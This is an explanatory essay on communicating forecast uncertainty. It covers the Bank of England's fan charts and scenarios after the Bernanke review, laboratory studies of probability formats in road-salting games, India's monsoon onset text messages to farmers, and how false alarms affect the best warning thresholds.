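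Staff then drew a fan chart around this central forecast, in the form the Bank has published since 1996. The fan's width is based on the Bank's forecasting errors since 2004, so it is wider for dates further ahead. The darkest band should contain the outcome on 30 occasions out of 100, and the whole fan on 90. A reader who would lose money if inflation passed 5% could see roughly how likely that was.

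The Committee could also make the fan lopsided. Suppose inflation has a 60% chance of being 2%, a 10% chance of being 1% and a 30% chance of being 4%. The most likely rate is 2%, but the average is 2.5%, because inflation is more likely to be well above 2% than below it. The Committee could use this skew to warn of high inflation without changing its central forecast.

The central forecast wasn't always what the Committee expected. In February 2021 the Bank forecast high unemployment because it assumed the government would end its furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers sent home in the pandemic. The government hadn't yet announced an extension, but most people expected one. The fan depended less on such assumptions than its centre did, because its width was based on past forecast errors, and failed assumptions had caused some of those.

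### Bernanke's case against the fan, and the replies

Bernanke recommended that the Bank eliminate its fan charts. He found that the Committee's adjustments to their width and skew had little or no explicit basis in data, so the charts looked more precise than they were. The Committee also adjusted the fans for inflation and unemployment separately, although a shock to one usually affects the other. Most of the journalists and investors he interviewed thought the charts communicated little, and the media rarely showed them.

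He wanted the Bank to keep its central forecast but give it less prominence, and to publish selected scenarios beside it. He also wanted the Bank to show its record of past errors and describe the balance of risks in words.

His criticism of the fan's skew is stronger than his criticism of its width, because he accepted past errors as a defensible starting point for measuring uncertainty. The Bank could therefore drop the skew and keep the fan. Describing the risks in words is the weakest part of the proposal, because readers of intelligence reports assign very different probabilities to "unlikely", and "risks to the upside" is even vaguer.

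*The Bernanke Review*, by Aikman and Barwell, collected replies from nearly 30 economists and commentators, including former members of the Committee. Many gave scenarios qualified support, and Tomasz Wieladek thought they could be a very effective addition. Opinion on the fan charts was more divided. Kate Barker thought the existing charts had probably outlived their time, but doubted that scenarios could show uncertainty about the effects of a known shock as easily. Michael Grady called the loss of a quantified balance of risks "a retrograde step".

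Charles Goodhart pointed out that the number of possible scenarios is huge, and that choosing among them is even more ad hoc than drawing a fan chart. Ben Nabarro worried that Committee members could use a range of scenarios to avoid the central questions of strategy. David Aikman raised a problem of accountability. Over a long period, anyone can check whether inflation falls inside the fan chart's bands as often as it should, but it is unclear how to check scenarios that have no probabilities.

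### Scenarios A, B and C

By early 2026 the Bank of England had adopted part of Bernanke's advice. Its February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contained a central projection that most of the Committee considered a reasonable baseline, and scenarios for other ways the economy might develop. Inflation was projected to fall to about 2% by the spring. Then a conflict in the Middle East disrupted energy supplies, and the price of oil rose from about $64 a barrel to an average of $100 in the weeks before the next report.

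The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (April 2026) contained three scenarios and no central projection. The scenarios differed mainly in energy prices and in "second-round effects", which happen when workers and firms respond to higher energy prices by raising wages and other prices.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price per barrel | Peaks at $108, ends at $72 | Peaks at $108, ends at $81 | Peaks at $130, ends at $92 |
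| Gas price per therm | Peaks at 114p, ends at about 60p | Peaks at 114p, ends at 86p | Peaks at 211p, ends at 104p |
| Second-round effects | None, partly because households cut spending more than usual | Modest | Strong and persistent |
| Peak inflation | 3.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Inflation in spring 2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The Bank said the scenarios illustrated a range of possible outcomes, but gave no probability for any scenario. It came closest when it said that scenario C's energy prices were in the upper tail of the range implied by options. An option to buy oil at a set price is worth more when traders think a large rise is likely, so option prices contain information about probabilities. They also reflect what traders will pay to insure against a large rise, which can make one look more likely than traders think it is.

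In his June speech *Central reservations*, Alan Taylor, a member of the Committee, said that staff had put the energy prices in Scenario C at roughly the 95th percentile of the outcomes implied by options (Taylor, 2026). That means about a 5% chance of higher prices. Because Scenario C also requires strong second-round effects, this 5% is not the probability of the scenario.

### What Taylor thought was missing

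According to Taylor, the Bank had left out its central projection only once before in recent memory. In May 2020, early in the pandemic, it published a single "illustrative scenario" instead. That scenario was still the Committee's best guess, whereas none of the three paths in April 2026 was.

Taylor argued for keeping a central forecast and its probabilities. He said that "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there". Inflation is no easier to predict when the Bank stops drawing the chart, and readers who don't see the uncertainty may lose trust in the Bank when it makes an ordinary error.

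Taylor also argued that scenarios need a baseline, because staff build each one by changing the data or the model behind a central case. If the central case is wrong, the scenarios will be too. To show what the April baseline would have looked like, he presented "Scenario T", for "traditional", which combined futures prices for energy with the usual judgement about second-round effects. Its inflation path was between those of Scenarios A and B. Staff could use a baseline without the Bank publishing it, so his case for publication relied on a further claim that households and firms need to know the most likely path, and that markets and commentators will supply one if the Bank doesn't.

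His other argument, which he credited to Goodhart, was that people tend to treat the middle of three scenarios as central. He offered no experimental evidence, but this seems plausible when the scenarios are labelled A, B and C. In April, the mistake would have had little effect on a reader's view of the most likely path, because B was close to T. Assuming that the risks on either side of B were similar would have been more misleading, because peak inflation was only 0.1 percentage points lower in A than in B but 2.5 points higher in C.

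Taylor also objected that energy prices and second-round effects both get worse from A to B to C, so readers can't tell how much each contributes. Three energy paths and three strengths of second-round effect make nine combinations, of which the Bank had published three. When Taylor plotted all nine, the energy price explained most of the differences in the first year, while second-round effects mattered more in the second and third. Readers therefore probably couldn't learn by Christmas whether wages were going to spiral.

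### What scenarios add

A year earlier, Clare Lombardelli, the Bank's deputy governor for monetary policy, had argued in *Central bank communications and uncertainty* (2025) that fan charts show how uncertain a forecast is but don't help people understand how and why the economy might turn out differently. Scenarios do this by telling a causal story, which is also easier to follow for people who find fan charts too technical. She thought the scenarios' main lessons for policymakers would often be about directions, not exact numbers.

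The April scenarios illustrate her point. A fan chart could have shown some chance of 6% inflation, but scenario C also showed how it might come about. Energy would stay expensive, people would come to expect high inflation, workers would ask for more pay and firms would pass on the cost. A reader who doubted one of those steps could give the scenario less weight.

Scenarios can also show that interest rates will depend on events. All three April scenarios assumed that Bank Rate, the Bank of England's main interest rate, would follow the market path and peak at about 4.2%. But the Bank also published a simulation in which it responded to Scenario C by raising Bank Rate to about 5.25% by early 2027. Inflation then peaked lower and returned to target sooner, but the economy was weaker and the risk of recession was greater. Bernanke warns that a scenario without such a response overstates the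 damage, so Scenario C's 6.2% shouldn't be read as what the Bank would allow.

There is some evidence that investors understood the scenarios. In a Bank survey, market participants gave different forecasts for Bank Rate under scenarios A, B and C, and Taylor found these forecasts broadly in line with how he thought the Bank would respond. The participants were professionals who follow the Bank closely, so the survey can't show whether the scenarios helped anyone else.

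### One firm deciding whether to hedge

Suppose a glassmaker read the April report while deciding whether to hedge its energy costs. If gas averages more than 150p a therm in any quarter of the next year, the firm will have to shut a furnace and lose £1 million. A hedge that would prevent this costs £150,000, so the firm's decision threshold is a 15% chance of such a quarter.

Gas passes 150p only in Scenario C, so a manager who takes B as the forecast won't buy the hedge, while one who gives each scenario a one-in-three chance will. C's prices are near the 95th percentile, which suggests about a 5% chance of prices above C's. But the furnace would shut at a much lower price than C's peak of 211p, so the chance of a shutdown is more than 5%. It could be above or below 15%, so knowing the percentile isn't enough to decide whether to buy the hedge.

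The Bank's fan charts wouldn't help much either, because they cover inflation, growth and unemployment. Suppose another forecaster publishes one for gas, showing a 19% chance of the price passing 150p. If the manager must decide today, that is enough to justify the hedge. But a manager who could wait a month would also want to know what news might change the 19%, which the chart doesn't show.

A forecast that combined the two formats might look like this, again with invented figures:

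| Energy supplies over the next year | Chance | Chance that gas passes 150p |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping from the Gulf recovers quickly | 50% | 2% |
| Shipping recovers slowly | 30% | 12% |
| Severe disruption continues | 20% | 70% |

Weighting the last column by the chances gives the same 19%, but the manager can see that most of the risk comes from severe disruption and that shipping is the thing to watch. The table also lets the manager calculate whether to wait, which neither the fan nor the three paths would allow. Suppose it will be clear in a month which row applies. If disruption looks severe, the hedge will then cost £600,000, and the firm would buy it only in that case. Waiting would cost an average of 0.2 × £600,000 + 0.3 × £120,000 + 0.5 × £20,000, or £166,000, so the firm should hedge now. If the later price were only £400,000, waiting would cost an average of £126,000, and the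 firm should wait.

The rows describe kinds of year rather than single price paths, because the chance that gas follows Scenario C's exact path is practically zero. Before giving C a 20% chance, a forecaster has to say which outcomes count as C, and the scenarios together have to cover every possibility without overlapping. Taylor similarly proposed that the Bank give guidance on how the risks are distributed across "bins".

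### Weights from scenario synthesis

In July 2026, Bank staff published *Making scenarios add up* (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which used a method called scenario synthesis to assign weights to the three scenarios in the April report. They started with a reference distribution, which gives the probability of each level of inflation without assuming any particular scenario, and took it from a survey in which UK firms gave probabilities for inflation a year ahead. They then turned each scenario from a single path into a distribution with its own spread, and looked for the mixture of the three that best matched the firms' answers.

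The best match to the firms' distribution gave nearly two-thirds of the weight to scenario B, one-third to C and almost none to A. It covered 99% of the risks in the middle and on both sides of that distribution. Without C, the extreme scenario, coverage fell to between 87% and 89%, so staff had good reason to include it.

The weights measure how useful each scenario is for reproducing what firms expected. Firms may be wrong, so C's weight doesn't mean that it had a one-in-three chance. A could also have been fairly likely despite its weight of almost zero. Inflation in spring 2027 was 2.9% in A and 3.2% in B, so A may have had little to add once B was in the mixture. C's weight doesn't conflict with the 95th percentile, because that percentile refers to energy prices and the synthesis looked only at inflation.

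The weights also depend on the reference distribution. When Brignone and colleagues compared simulated interest rates with the distribution implied by options, scenario C's weight was two-fifths. They note that policymakers may hold different views of the risks and weight the scenarios differently. They plan to extend the method to inflation, growth and interest rates together.

Scenario synthesis is therefore a good way to check whether a set of scenarios leaves a gap, but it is a poor substitute for the forecaster's own probabilities. It also supports Taylor's remark about the fan, because staff needed a full probability distribution before they could weight the scenarios. If they trust that distribution, they could publish it too.

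### The July and November reports

In July, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) restored the central projection and added "milder" and "adverse" scenarios, which staff had chosen partly using scenario synthesis. Inflation peaked at about 3.2% in the central projection, 3% in the milder scenario and 4.5% in the adverse one. The new names made it easier to tell which path was central.

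The report also had fan charts, but the Bank now bases them only on past errors and no longer skews them to show the balance of risks. This deals with Bernanke's objection to ungrounded adjustments, but the charts can now conflict with the text. The Committee wrote that high inflation was a greater risk than low inflation, while the fan gave high inflation no extra weight. The Committee also judged outcomes like April's Scenario C "less likely" than the adverse scenario, without saying how likely either was. The glassmaker would have learned which risk was greater, but not whether the risks passed 15%.

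Energy prices rose again in the autumn. The central projection in the Bank of England's latest *Monetary Policy Report* (November 2026) had inflation reaching about 5% in mid-2027, and the Committee raised Bank Rate to 4%. Firms' energy costs had not yet risen much. The Bank's regional contacts thought this was partly because more firms had hedges and fixed-price contracts than before the 2022 energy shock, but many of those will expire.

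| November projection | Inflation, end of 2027 | Inflation, end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker demand | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Central | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| Adverse inflation | 5.5% | 2.2% |

The "weaker demand" scenario uses the same energy prices as the central projection, so readers can see what would happen if households and firms ran short of money and second-round effects never appeared. This partly addresses Taylor's complaint about changing everything at once, though the adverse scenario still changes both energy prices and second-round effects. The fans again have no skew, and the scenarios have no probabilities.

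### How other central banks handle interest rates

All three of the Bank of England's November projections assume that Bank Rate will follow the market path to 4.9% by the end of 2027. A firm with a variable-rate loan might mistake this assumption for the Bank's forecast of rates. Market rates include a premium for risk, and the Bank's own illustrative rules gave somewhat lower rates than the market path after the near term in the central projection.

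Other central banks deal with this condition differently. The table shows their practice when Bernanke reviewed it in 2024.

| Central bank | Interest rates behind the forecast | Published scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Riksbank (Sweden) and Norges Bank (Norway) | Their own forecast, which they publish | Few, with the interest-rate response |
| European Central Bank | The market path | Yes, without the interest-rate response |
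| Bank of Canada | Staff's own path, unpublished | Rarely |
| US Federal Reserve | Staff's own forecast, unpublished | Rarely or never |

Federal Reserve policymakers also publish their individual rate projections anonymously in a chart called the dot plot, but staff don't use them in the forecast.

Taylor favours an approach like that of the Riksbank, which publishes its own rate path with a range of outcomes around it. Borrowers can then see what the central bank expects to do, and the inflation forecast is based on the same path. When the Riksbank adds a scenario, borrowers can also see how rates would change in that scenario.

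The main worry is that people will treat the path as a promise. Bernanke made no formal recommendation on whether to publish one, and *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* (Aikman and Barwell, 2026) lists this among the issues that economists went on to debate. Adrian Pagan warned from Australian experience that people start making decisions as if a suggested path were certain. But staff at central banks that publish their own paths told Bernanke that markets treat the paths as forecasts and sometimes disagree with them. Publishing a range around the path should make it easier for people to treat it as a forecast, because they are less likely to take a range as a promise.

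For a borrower, the Swedish format is more useful than three scenarios that all assume the market path. But if the central bank publishes a scenario in which rates rise to 6%, a firm can't use it to decide whether to pay for a fixed-rate loan unless the bank also says how likely that scenario is.

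## Presenting probabilities to the people who must decide

Someone who knows the chance of an event and their own decision threshold can work out whether to act. But people may misread the number, distrust it or never think about a threshold. Researchers have studied this mainly with games in which players earn more by deciding well, and less often with forecasts sent to people who use them at work.

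### A road-salting game played for money

For *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information in Weather Forecasts* (2006), Roulston, Bolton and colleagues asked 51 students at Pennsylvania State University to run an imaginary road maintenance company. In each of three games, the students decided on 30 successive nights whether to salt the roads for 1,000 tokens. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a penalty that ranged from 2,000 tokens on Saturdays to 10,000 on Wednesdays. On average, salting was therefore worth its cost when the chance of freezing was above 50% on Saturdays, but above only 10% on Wednesdays. At the end, the researchers picked one game at random for each student and paid a dollar for every 1,000 tokens left.

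Every student saw a forecast of the overnight low. One group knew only that the forecasts missed by about 2°F on average. Another group also saw the standard error for each night, and knew that the temperature had a two-thirds chance of being within that distance of the forecast. The last group saw the standard error and the chance of freezing.

Knowing each night's standard error is useful because the same forecast low can require different decisions. Suppose the forecast low is 34°F on a Friday, when the threshold is 25%. If the standard error is 2°F, the chance of freezing is about 16%, and the company shouldn't salt. If the standard error is 4°F, the chance is about 31%, and it should. Students who knew only the average error couldn't distinguish these two nights.

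| Information with the temperature | Students | Expected profit (tokens) | Variance of profit (millions) | Actual profit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 17 | 14,180 | 46 | 14,530 |
| Error for that night | 19 | 15,590 | 32 | 14,530 |
| Error for that night and chance of freezing | 15 | 15,840 | 34 | 14,690 |

Expected profit is what a student's decisions would have earned on average across all the ways the weather could have turned out. Knowing the nightly error raised expected profit by about 10% and cut the variance, a measure of risk, by about 30%. Actual profits hardly differed, because all the students faced the same 90 nights and the luck of those nights didn't average out. Expected profit is the fairer measure of a decision, but the actual profits show that three months can be too short to notice that better forecasts are helping.

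Adding the chance of freezing made no significant difference once students had the nightly error. With only 15 students in that group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, and no group saw the probability without the error. The differences between groups were also smaller in the last game, partly because fewer of its nights were close enough to freezing for the extra information to change a decision.

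### Percentages, frequencies and advice

Susan Joslyn's laboratory at the University of Washington adapted the game to compare more formats. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes three experiments from this work. Joslyn and LeClerc had published their main findings in 2012.

In the first experiment, 304 students decided whether to salt on each of 120 nights. Salting cost $1,000 of virtual money and the penalty for an untreated freeze was $6,000, so the students should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Some saw only a temperature. Others also saw a percentage ("a 20% chance"), a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this") or a computer's recommendation to salt or not, based on the 17% threshold. On half of the nights, the forecast errors were twice as large as on the others.

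The table gives results for students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. The extra cost is the expected cost of their decisions minus that of the best possible decisions.

| Format | Extra cost per night | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $293 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percentage | $223 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and frequency | $205 | 2.8 |

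Giving the probability as a percentage or a frequency led to significantly better decisions than giving the temperature alone, and to more trust. The two formats worked about equally well. Advice alone made no significant difference, even though following it every night would have been the best strategy.

Probabilities helped most when the forecasts were poor. On nights when salting was the right choice, doubling the forecast error made students without probabilities salt less often, only 58% of the time. Students with probabilities salted 72% of the time, more often than they did when the forecasts were accurate. A larger error can raise the chance of freezing while making the temperature forecast less believable, and only students with probabilities could see that the risk had risen.

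These benefits disappeared among the students who saw the less accurate forecasts first. They trusted the forecasts less, and the format made no significant difference to their decisions, even after the forecasts improved. A forecaster who has lost readers' trust may therefore gain little by adding a percentage.

Percentages also had a drawback just above the threshold. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw percentages failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. They seem to have found a number like 20% reassuring, even though it was high enough that they should have salted. When the chance was between 10% and 16%, students who saw percentages did better, salting unnecessarily only 10% of the time, compared with 30% for the temperature-only group.

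The second experiment tested whether students would make better use of advice if they understood it. Some read how the computer compared the cost of salting with the penalty, and others read that following the advice would pay off in the long run. Neither explanation reduced their costs or significantly increased their trust. Still, students given advice without an explanation made fewer mistakes near the threshold than those given only a temperature.

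In the third experiment, students who received both advice and a probability had an expected cost of $1,034 a night with percentages or $1,054 with frequencies, compared with $1,121 for those who saw only the temperature. No group saw the probability without the advice, so the experiment can't show how much the advice contributed, though LeClerc considers the result strong evidence for combining the two. LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) reported in an earlier conference summary, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, that adding recommendations to probabilities didn't improve on the probabilities alone. The experiments therefore provide stronger support for adding a probability to advice than for the reverse.

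### Which readers can use a number

Most of these players were students at good universities, who may be better with numbers than other people. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, used three road-salting studies to examine how age, education and numeracy affected decisions. More numerate people made better decisions when they saw probabilities, while the effects of age and education were inconsistent. Seeing probabilities did not make any group's decisions substantially worse.

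When Grounds considered numeracy on its own, more numerate people made better decisions whatever the format, so numeracy may help people make the decision as well as read the forecast. LeClerc asked students how they had decided and found signs of the same difficulty. Those who described a percentage threshold put it at about 31% on average, although the best threshold was 17%. Only two of the 155 students who had seen a percentage or a frequency mentioned weighing the cost of salting against the penalty. Students decided better with a probability, but few consciously used the cost-loss rule.

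Ripberger and colleagues (2022) reviewed this research more widely in *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* and concluded that ordinary people can understand probabilities and use them in decisions if forecasters present them carefully. The evidence is strongest for short-term weather decisions with clear costs and quick feedback. The same format may be less helpful to a family deciding whether to move away from a coast, because the costs are unclear and feedback is slow.

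### Election forecasts and misread ranges

A correct probability can still mislead people. Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to win 52% of the vote in a two-way race, with a standard error of two percentage points. The candidate then has about an 84% chance of winning. Both numbers describe the same forecast, but 52% looks like a close race and 84% can look like a landslide, especially to someone who mistakes it for a share of the vote.

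In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) compared two ways of presenting an election forecast. People who saw a candidate's chance of winning were more certain of the result than people who saw a projected vote share, and many confused the two numbers. In a separate game in which voting cost money, players were less likely to vote when the win probability strongly favored one side.

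A candidate with an expected 52% of the vote may be a strong favourite, so greater certainty about the result isn't necessarily a mistake. A company preparing for a change of government needs to know the chance of winning, which it could badly underestimate from the vote share. Voters who want to know whether their vote might matter need to know the chance of a very close result, which neither number gives directly. A forecaster could write "an 84% chance of winning, with an expected 52% of the vote", and add the chance that the margin will be below one percentage point.

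Ranges cause a different mistake. A forecaster may write "35°F, 31–39°F" to mean that tonight's low will probably be between 31 and 39°F, but some readers take 31°F for the low and 39°F for the day's high. In *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and the Impact of Visualizations*, Savelli and Joslyn (2013) found this confusion more often among people who saw the range as a graphic than among those who read it in words. Writing "tonight's low has an 80% chance of being between 31 and 39°F" is safer because it identifies which temperature is uncertain. Roulston's students used ranges well, but their instructions explained what the standard error meant.

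### Defining the start of the monsoon for farmers

In May and June 2025, India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent about 38 million farmers in 13 states text messages forecasting the start of the monsoon. The farmers had different crops, incomes and access to irrigation. Aitken and colleagues developed the forecasts by combining AI weather models with historical records, and their Proposition 1 implies that calibrated probabilities should serve such a varied group at least as well as a yes/no message.

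Aitken and colleagues first had to define the start of the monsoon. They adapted a definition from agricultural research. The monsoon starts on the first day of a five-day wet spell that brings at least the usual amount of rain for such a spell in that area. The spell doesn't count if any ten-day period in the next 30 days brings less than 5 mm in total, because a farmer who plants after the first heavy rain can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows.

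Focus groups showed that farmers generally didn't regard rain in April or May as part of the monsoon, even when it met this definition. The researchers therefore counted only dates after India's weather service declared that the monsoon had reached Kerala, the southern state where it normally arrives first.

This definition suits planting decisions but makes forecasting harder. To say whether the monsoon will start within 15 days, a forecaster has to look 45 days ahead, because a dry spell could follow. The AI models couldn't predict rainfall that far ahead, so Aitken and colleagues combined the models' forecasts with records of when early rains had lasted. The system gave a predicted wet spell more weight on dates when such spells had usually been the start of lasting rain.

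The definition can also be applied only in hindsight. During a wet spell, a farmer can't know whether the monsoon has started, because that depends on the weather over the next 30 days. This is one reason to give the farmer a probability.

### What a farmer learns from waiting

The probabilities drawn from past records also had to be adjusted for the current season. In the region described earlier, the chance that the monsoon starts in the week after 26 June rises from 9% to 42% if it has not started by that date. The monsoon therefore starts after 26 June in about 21% of years (9% ÷ 0.42), and in about 9 of every 21 of those years it starts within the first week.

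Aitken and colleagues built this updating into their forecasts and issued new ones every week. They also required any forecast they sent out to be more accurate than the updated historical chances. At lead times longer than a week, the AI models couldn't meet this standard without the historical records.

In 2025, the monsoon reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, but by 29 May it had stopped moving north and didn't resume for more than two weeks. Farmers further north who took the early arrival as a sign of an early season could have planted too soon. Aitken and colleagues found that their forecasts predicted the unusually dry period and were about 20% more accurate, by the Brier score, than the fixed historical chances.

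The rollout had problems with scale and timing. Each forecast covered an area a little over 200 km across, and the start of the rains can vary within an area that large. In seven areas, the monsoon had already started under the farming definition before any message went out. In five more, one forecast went out one to three days after the start. The ministry had kept sending messages until the weather service, which used a different definition, declared that the monsoon had arrived over at least half of an area.

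### Writing and testing the monsoon messages

Precision Development (PxD), a nonprofit that gives farmers digital advice, led the design of the messages. Farmers had commented on similar messages in a 2024 pilot. According to PxD's *Scaling Insights*, they wanted precise dates for the start of the monsoon, information about how accurate past forecasts had been, and short, simple wording.

When people want precise dates but the forecast is uncertain, one compromise is to give a range of dates and the chance that it is right. An onset forecast for the state of Telangana, which PxD used in the pilot, gave a nine-day range about 40 days ahead. The research network J-PAL reports that tests against 50 years of records suggested this forecast was right about 73% of the time. A farmer who reads "probably between 10 and 18 June; forecasts like this are right about 7 times in 10" gets usable dates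 and a warning that they may be wrong.

For the 2025 programme, the researchers used focus groups to help farmers understand the probabilities. The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, which led the choice of models, says farmers liked to know the odds of a forecast being correct. The messages went out in Hindi, Odia, Marathi, Bangla and Punjabi.

A message for the region with the 42% chance could read as follows:

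"26 June: Lasting monsoon rain has not started in your area. There is a 42% chance that it will start by 3 July. A few wet days followed by ten dry days do not count. The next forecast is on 3 July."

This invented example gives the event, the period, the probability and the dates in four short sentences. It leaves the farmer to decide whether to plant. It still needs testing, because a farmer might read 42% as the share of the district that will get rain, as many people do with ordinary rain forecasts.

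PxD has also compared formats directly by randomly assigning users of its rainfall service for coffee farmers in Karnataka to different kinds of forecast. According to PxD's *Digital delivery of weather forecasts to millions of farmers*, farmers responded better to a forecast that gave a 60% chance of at least an inch of rain and a median of 1.3 inches than to one that gave only the 1.3 inches. PxD looked at engagement, reliance, trust and comprehension. This is useful evidence from outside a university laboratory, but farmers can like and understand a forecast without making better decisions with it.

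### Evidence from farmers' choices

An earlier trial in about 250 Telangana villages, summarized in PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*, provides some evidence that farmers act on monsoon forecasts. Farmers who learned that the season would be longer than they had expected planted more land, tried new crops and invested more, while those who learned that it would be shorter cultivated less land. These opposite responses are more convincing evidence than a general rise in spending would have been.

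The evidence for the 2025 programme is weaker so far. In phone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31% to 52% of farmers said they had adjusted their planting decisions, according to AgriTimes' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing* (kharif is the summer cropping season). But farmers adjust their plans every year, and the surveys had no comparison group to show how many would have done so without the messages.

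A randomized comparison in the state of Odisha could provide more evidence. The state government's system for recorded voice calls couldn't handle every area, so the government randomly chose 57 administrative blocks to receive them. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes surveys of 1,007 farmers from these blocks and 1,051 from blocks without the calls. The surveys covered whether farmers remembered and understood the forecasts, when and what they planted, and how their crops did.

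The national programme sent text messages with the forecasts to all the blocks, including those in both groups of the experiment. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding voice calls, which may be large for people who can't read, rather than the effect of having a forecast. If the two groups did not differ, the text messages might still have been valuable, or farmers might have passed the forecasts on to neighbours in other blocks. Harigaya (2025), in *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*, also warns that the state's list of farmers may differ slightly from the list used for the text messages. PxD's registry lists the experiment as completed but gives no results.

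Michael Kremer, an economist who helped lead the programme, estimated that such forecasts probably bring farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spends. That is plausible because text messages are cheap, but Kremer gave the estimate before the researchers had finished surveying farmers. The Odisha results won't show whether he is right, because they compare two ways of delivering the forecast.

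India expanded its forecasts in 2026. The weather service launched its own AI monsoon model in May, according to Mukherjee's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026). Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers* describes forecast probabilities up to four weeks ahead for more than 3,000 sub-districts in 16 states. In Telangana, farmers can receive them on WhatsApp as text, or as voice notes or images, which should help those who have trouble reading.

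One forecast that season gave a range without a probability. On 15 May, the weather service forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala by 26 May, according to Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*. The forecast had a four-day margin of error. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026), the monsoon arrived about five days after that margin ended. Because the forecast didn't state the chance of arrival within the margin, readers couldn't tell whether to expect such a miss once in three years or once in thirty. The miss is weak evidence about the local forecasts, since the arrival date in Kerala has hardly any correlation with the start of the rains in the rest of India.

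### How false alarms change the best warning threshold

Many people receive a warning instead of a probability, and they may stop listening if too many warnings are false. Roulston and Smith illustrate the problem with Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. They suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The cost-loss ratio is 60/600, so the boy should call for help once the chance of a wolf reaches 10%. If he does, up to 90% of his warnings could be false alarms, and the villagers may stay at home.

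This can raise the best threshold. Suppose, for example, that each household in a town can spend $100 to prepare for a storm that would otherwise cost it $1,000. The households should prepare whenever the chance of a storm is above 10%. Over several years, forecasters give a 20% chance on 40 days and a 70% chance on 10 days, and 15 storms occur. Suppose also that the share of households that act on warnings equals the share of warnings that come true.

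| Forecasters warn when the chance is | Warnings | False alarms | Households that obey | Average cost if all obeyed | Average cost in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 50 | 35 | 30% | $5,000 | $12,000 |
| 70% or more | 10 | 3 | 70% | $9,000 | $10,800 |

If every household obeyed, the forecasters should warn on all 50 days. But so few households obey frequent warnings that the town does better with ten, even though eight storms then arrive without a warning.

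Roulston and Smith work this out more generally. Let c be the cost-loss ratio, t the probability at which forecasters issue a warning, and q the share of people who act on it. If all forecast probabilities from 0 to 100% are equally common, the average cost as a share of the possible loss is

1/2 + qc(1 − t) − q(1 − t²)/2.

The 1/2 is the average loss if nobody acts. The next term adds the cost of precautions, and the last subtracts the losses that they prevent. If q stays the same whatever the threshold, the cost is lowest when t = c, as in the basic rule. But if people obey more often when warnings are more certain, so that q = t, the best threshold is

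t = (2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)) / 3.

For a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, the best threshold is 59%. Raising the threshold from 10% to 59% would lower the average cost from 46% to 33% of the possible loss. Even when precautions cost almost nothing, the best threshold is about 58%, close to the 60% that the UK Met Office used for its early warnings.

That match supports the Met Office's threshold less strongly than it seems to. Severe storms are rare, and forecasts that give them a high probability are rarer still. When Roulston and Smith allowed for this, a threshold near 60% was best only for people who were very intolerant of false alarms, and using it instead of the cost-loss ratio reduced costs by less than 5%. Raising the threshold above the cost-loss ratio helped much more when the event was fairly common and people were only moderately intolerant. In the most favourable case with a cost-loss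 ratio of 0.01, a threshold of about 30% cut costs by more than half.

The weakest part of the model is the assumed link between false alarms and obedience, which Roulston and Smith call poorly understood. The evidence is mixed. LeClerc cites research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily for a hurricane said they would do so again. But in the road-salting game, where almost 60% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, students followed the advice for an average of only three nights before first ignoring it.

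### Raising the threshold or adding the probability

LeClerc tested two remedies for false alarms with another 388 students. The penalty was now $5,000, so the best threshold was 20%. Different groups received advice to salt when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and half of them also saw the probability.

| Advice to salt when the chance is at least | False alarms as a share of warnings | Cost per night with advice only | Cost per night with advice and probability |
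|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who saw only a temperature had an expected cost of $1,084. Raising the threshold for advice from 20% to 30% didn't significantly improve decisions, trust or compliance. Adding the probability to the advice with the 20% threshold improved decisions and compliance, and perhaps trust.

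The experiment supports adding probabilities more strongly than it counts against raising thresholds. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% reduced the share of false alarms only from 64% to 60%, and students may not have noticed such a small change. A town that cut its share of false alarms from 70% to 30%, as in the storm example, might get a much stronger response.

Adding the probability also increased compliance only modestly. LeClerc's compliance score, which compares students' choices with those of students who had no advice, was about 8% higher with the probability. If obedience to frequent storm warnings rose by the same proportion, it would go from 30% to about 32%, but it would have to exceed 42% for frequent warnings to beat rare ones in the example. The calculation leaves out the fact that households that see the probability can also prepare on days without a warning.

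### When to put a recommendation beside the probability

A forecaster has good reason to recommend an action when readers' thresholds are known and similar. Everyone who maintains roads under the same contract faces the same cost and penalty, so "20% chance of freezing, so salt tonight" suits them all. A single recommendation would be poor advice for a mixed group of farmers. The Indian forecasters didn't know which farmers had irrigation or a second income, so they had no basis for telling all 38 million when to plant.

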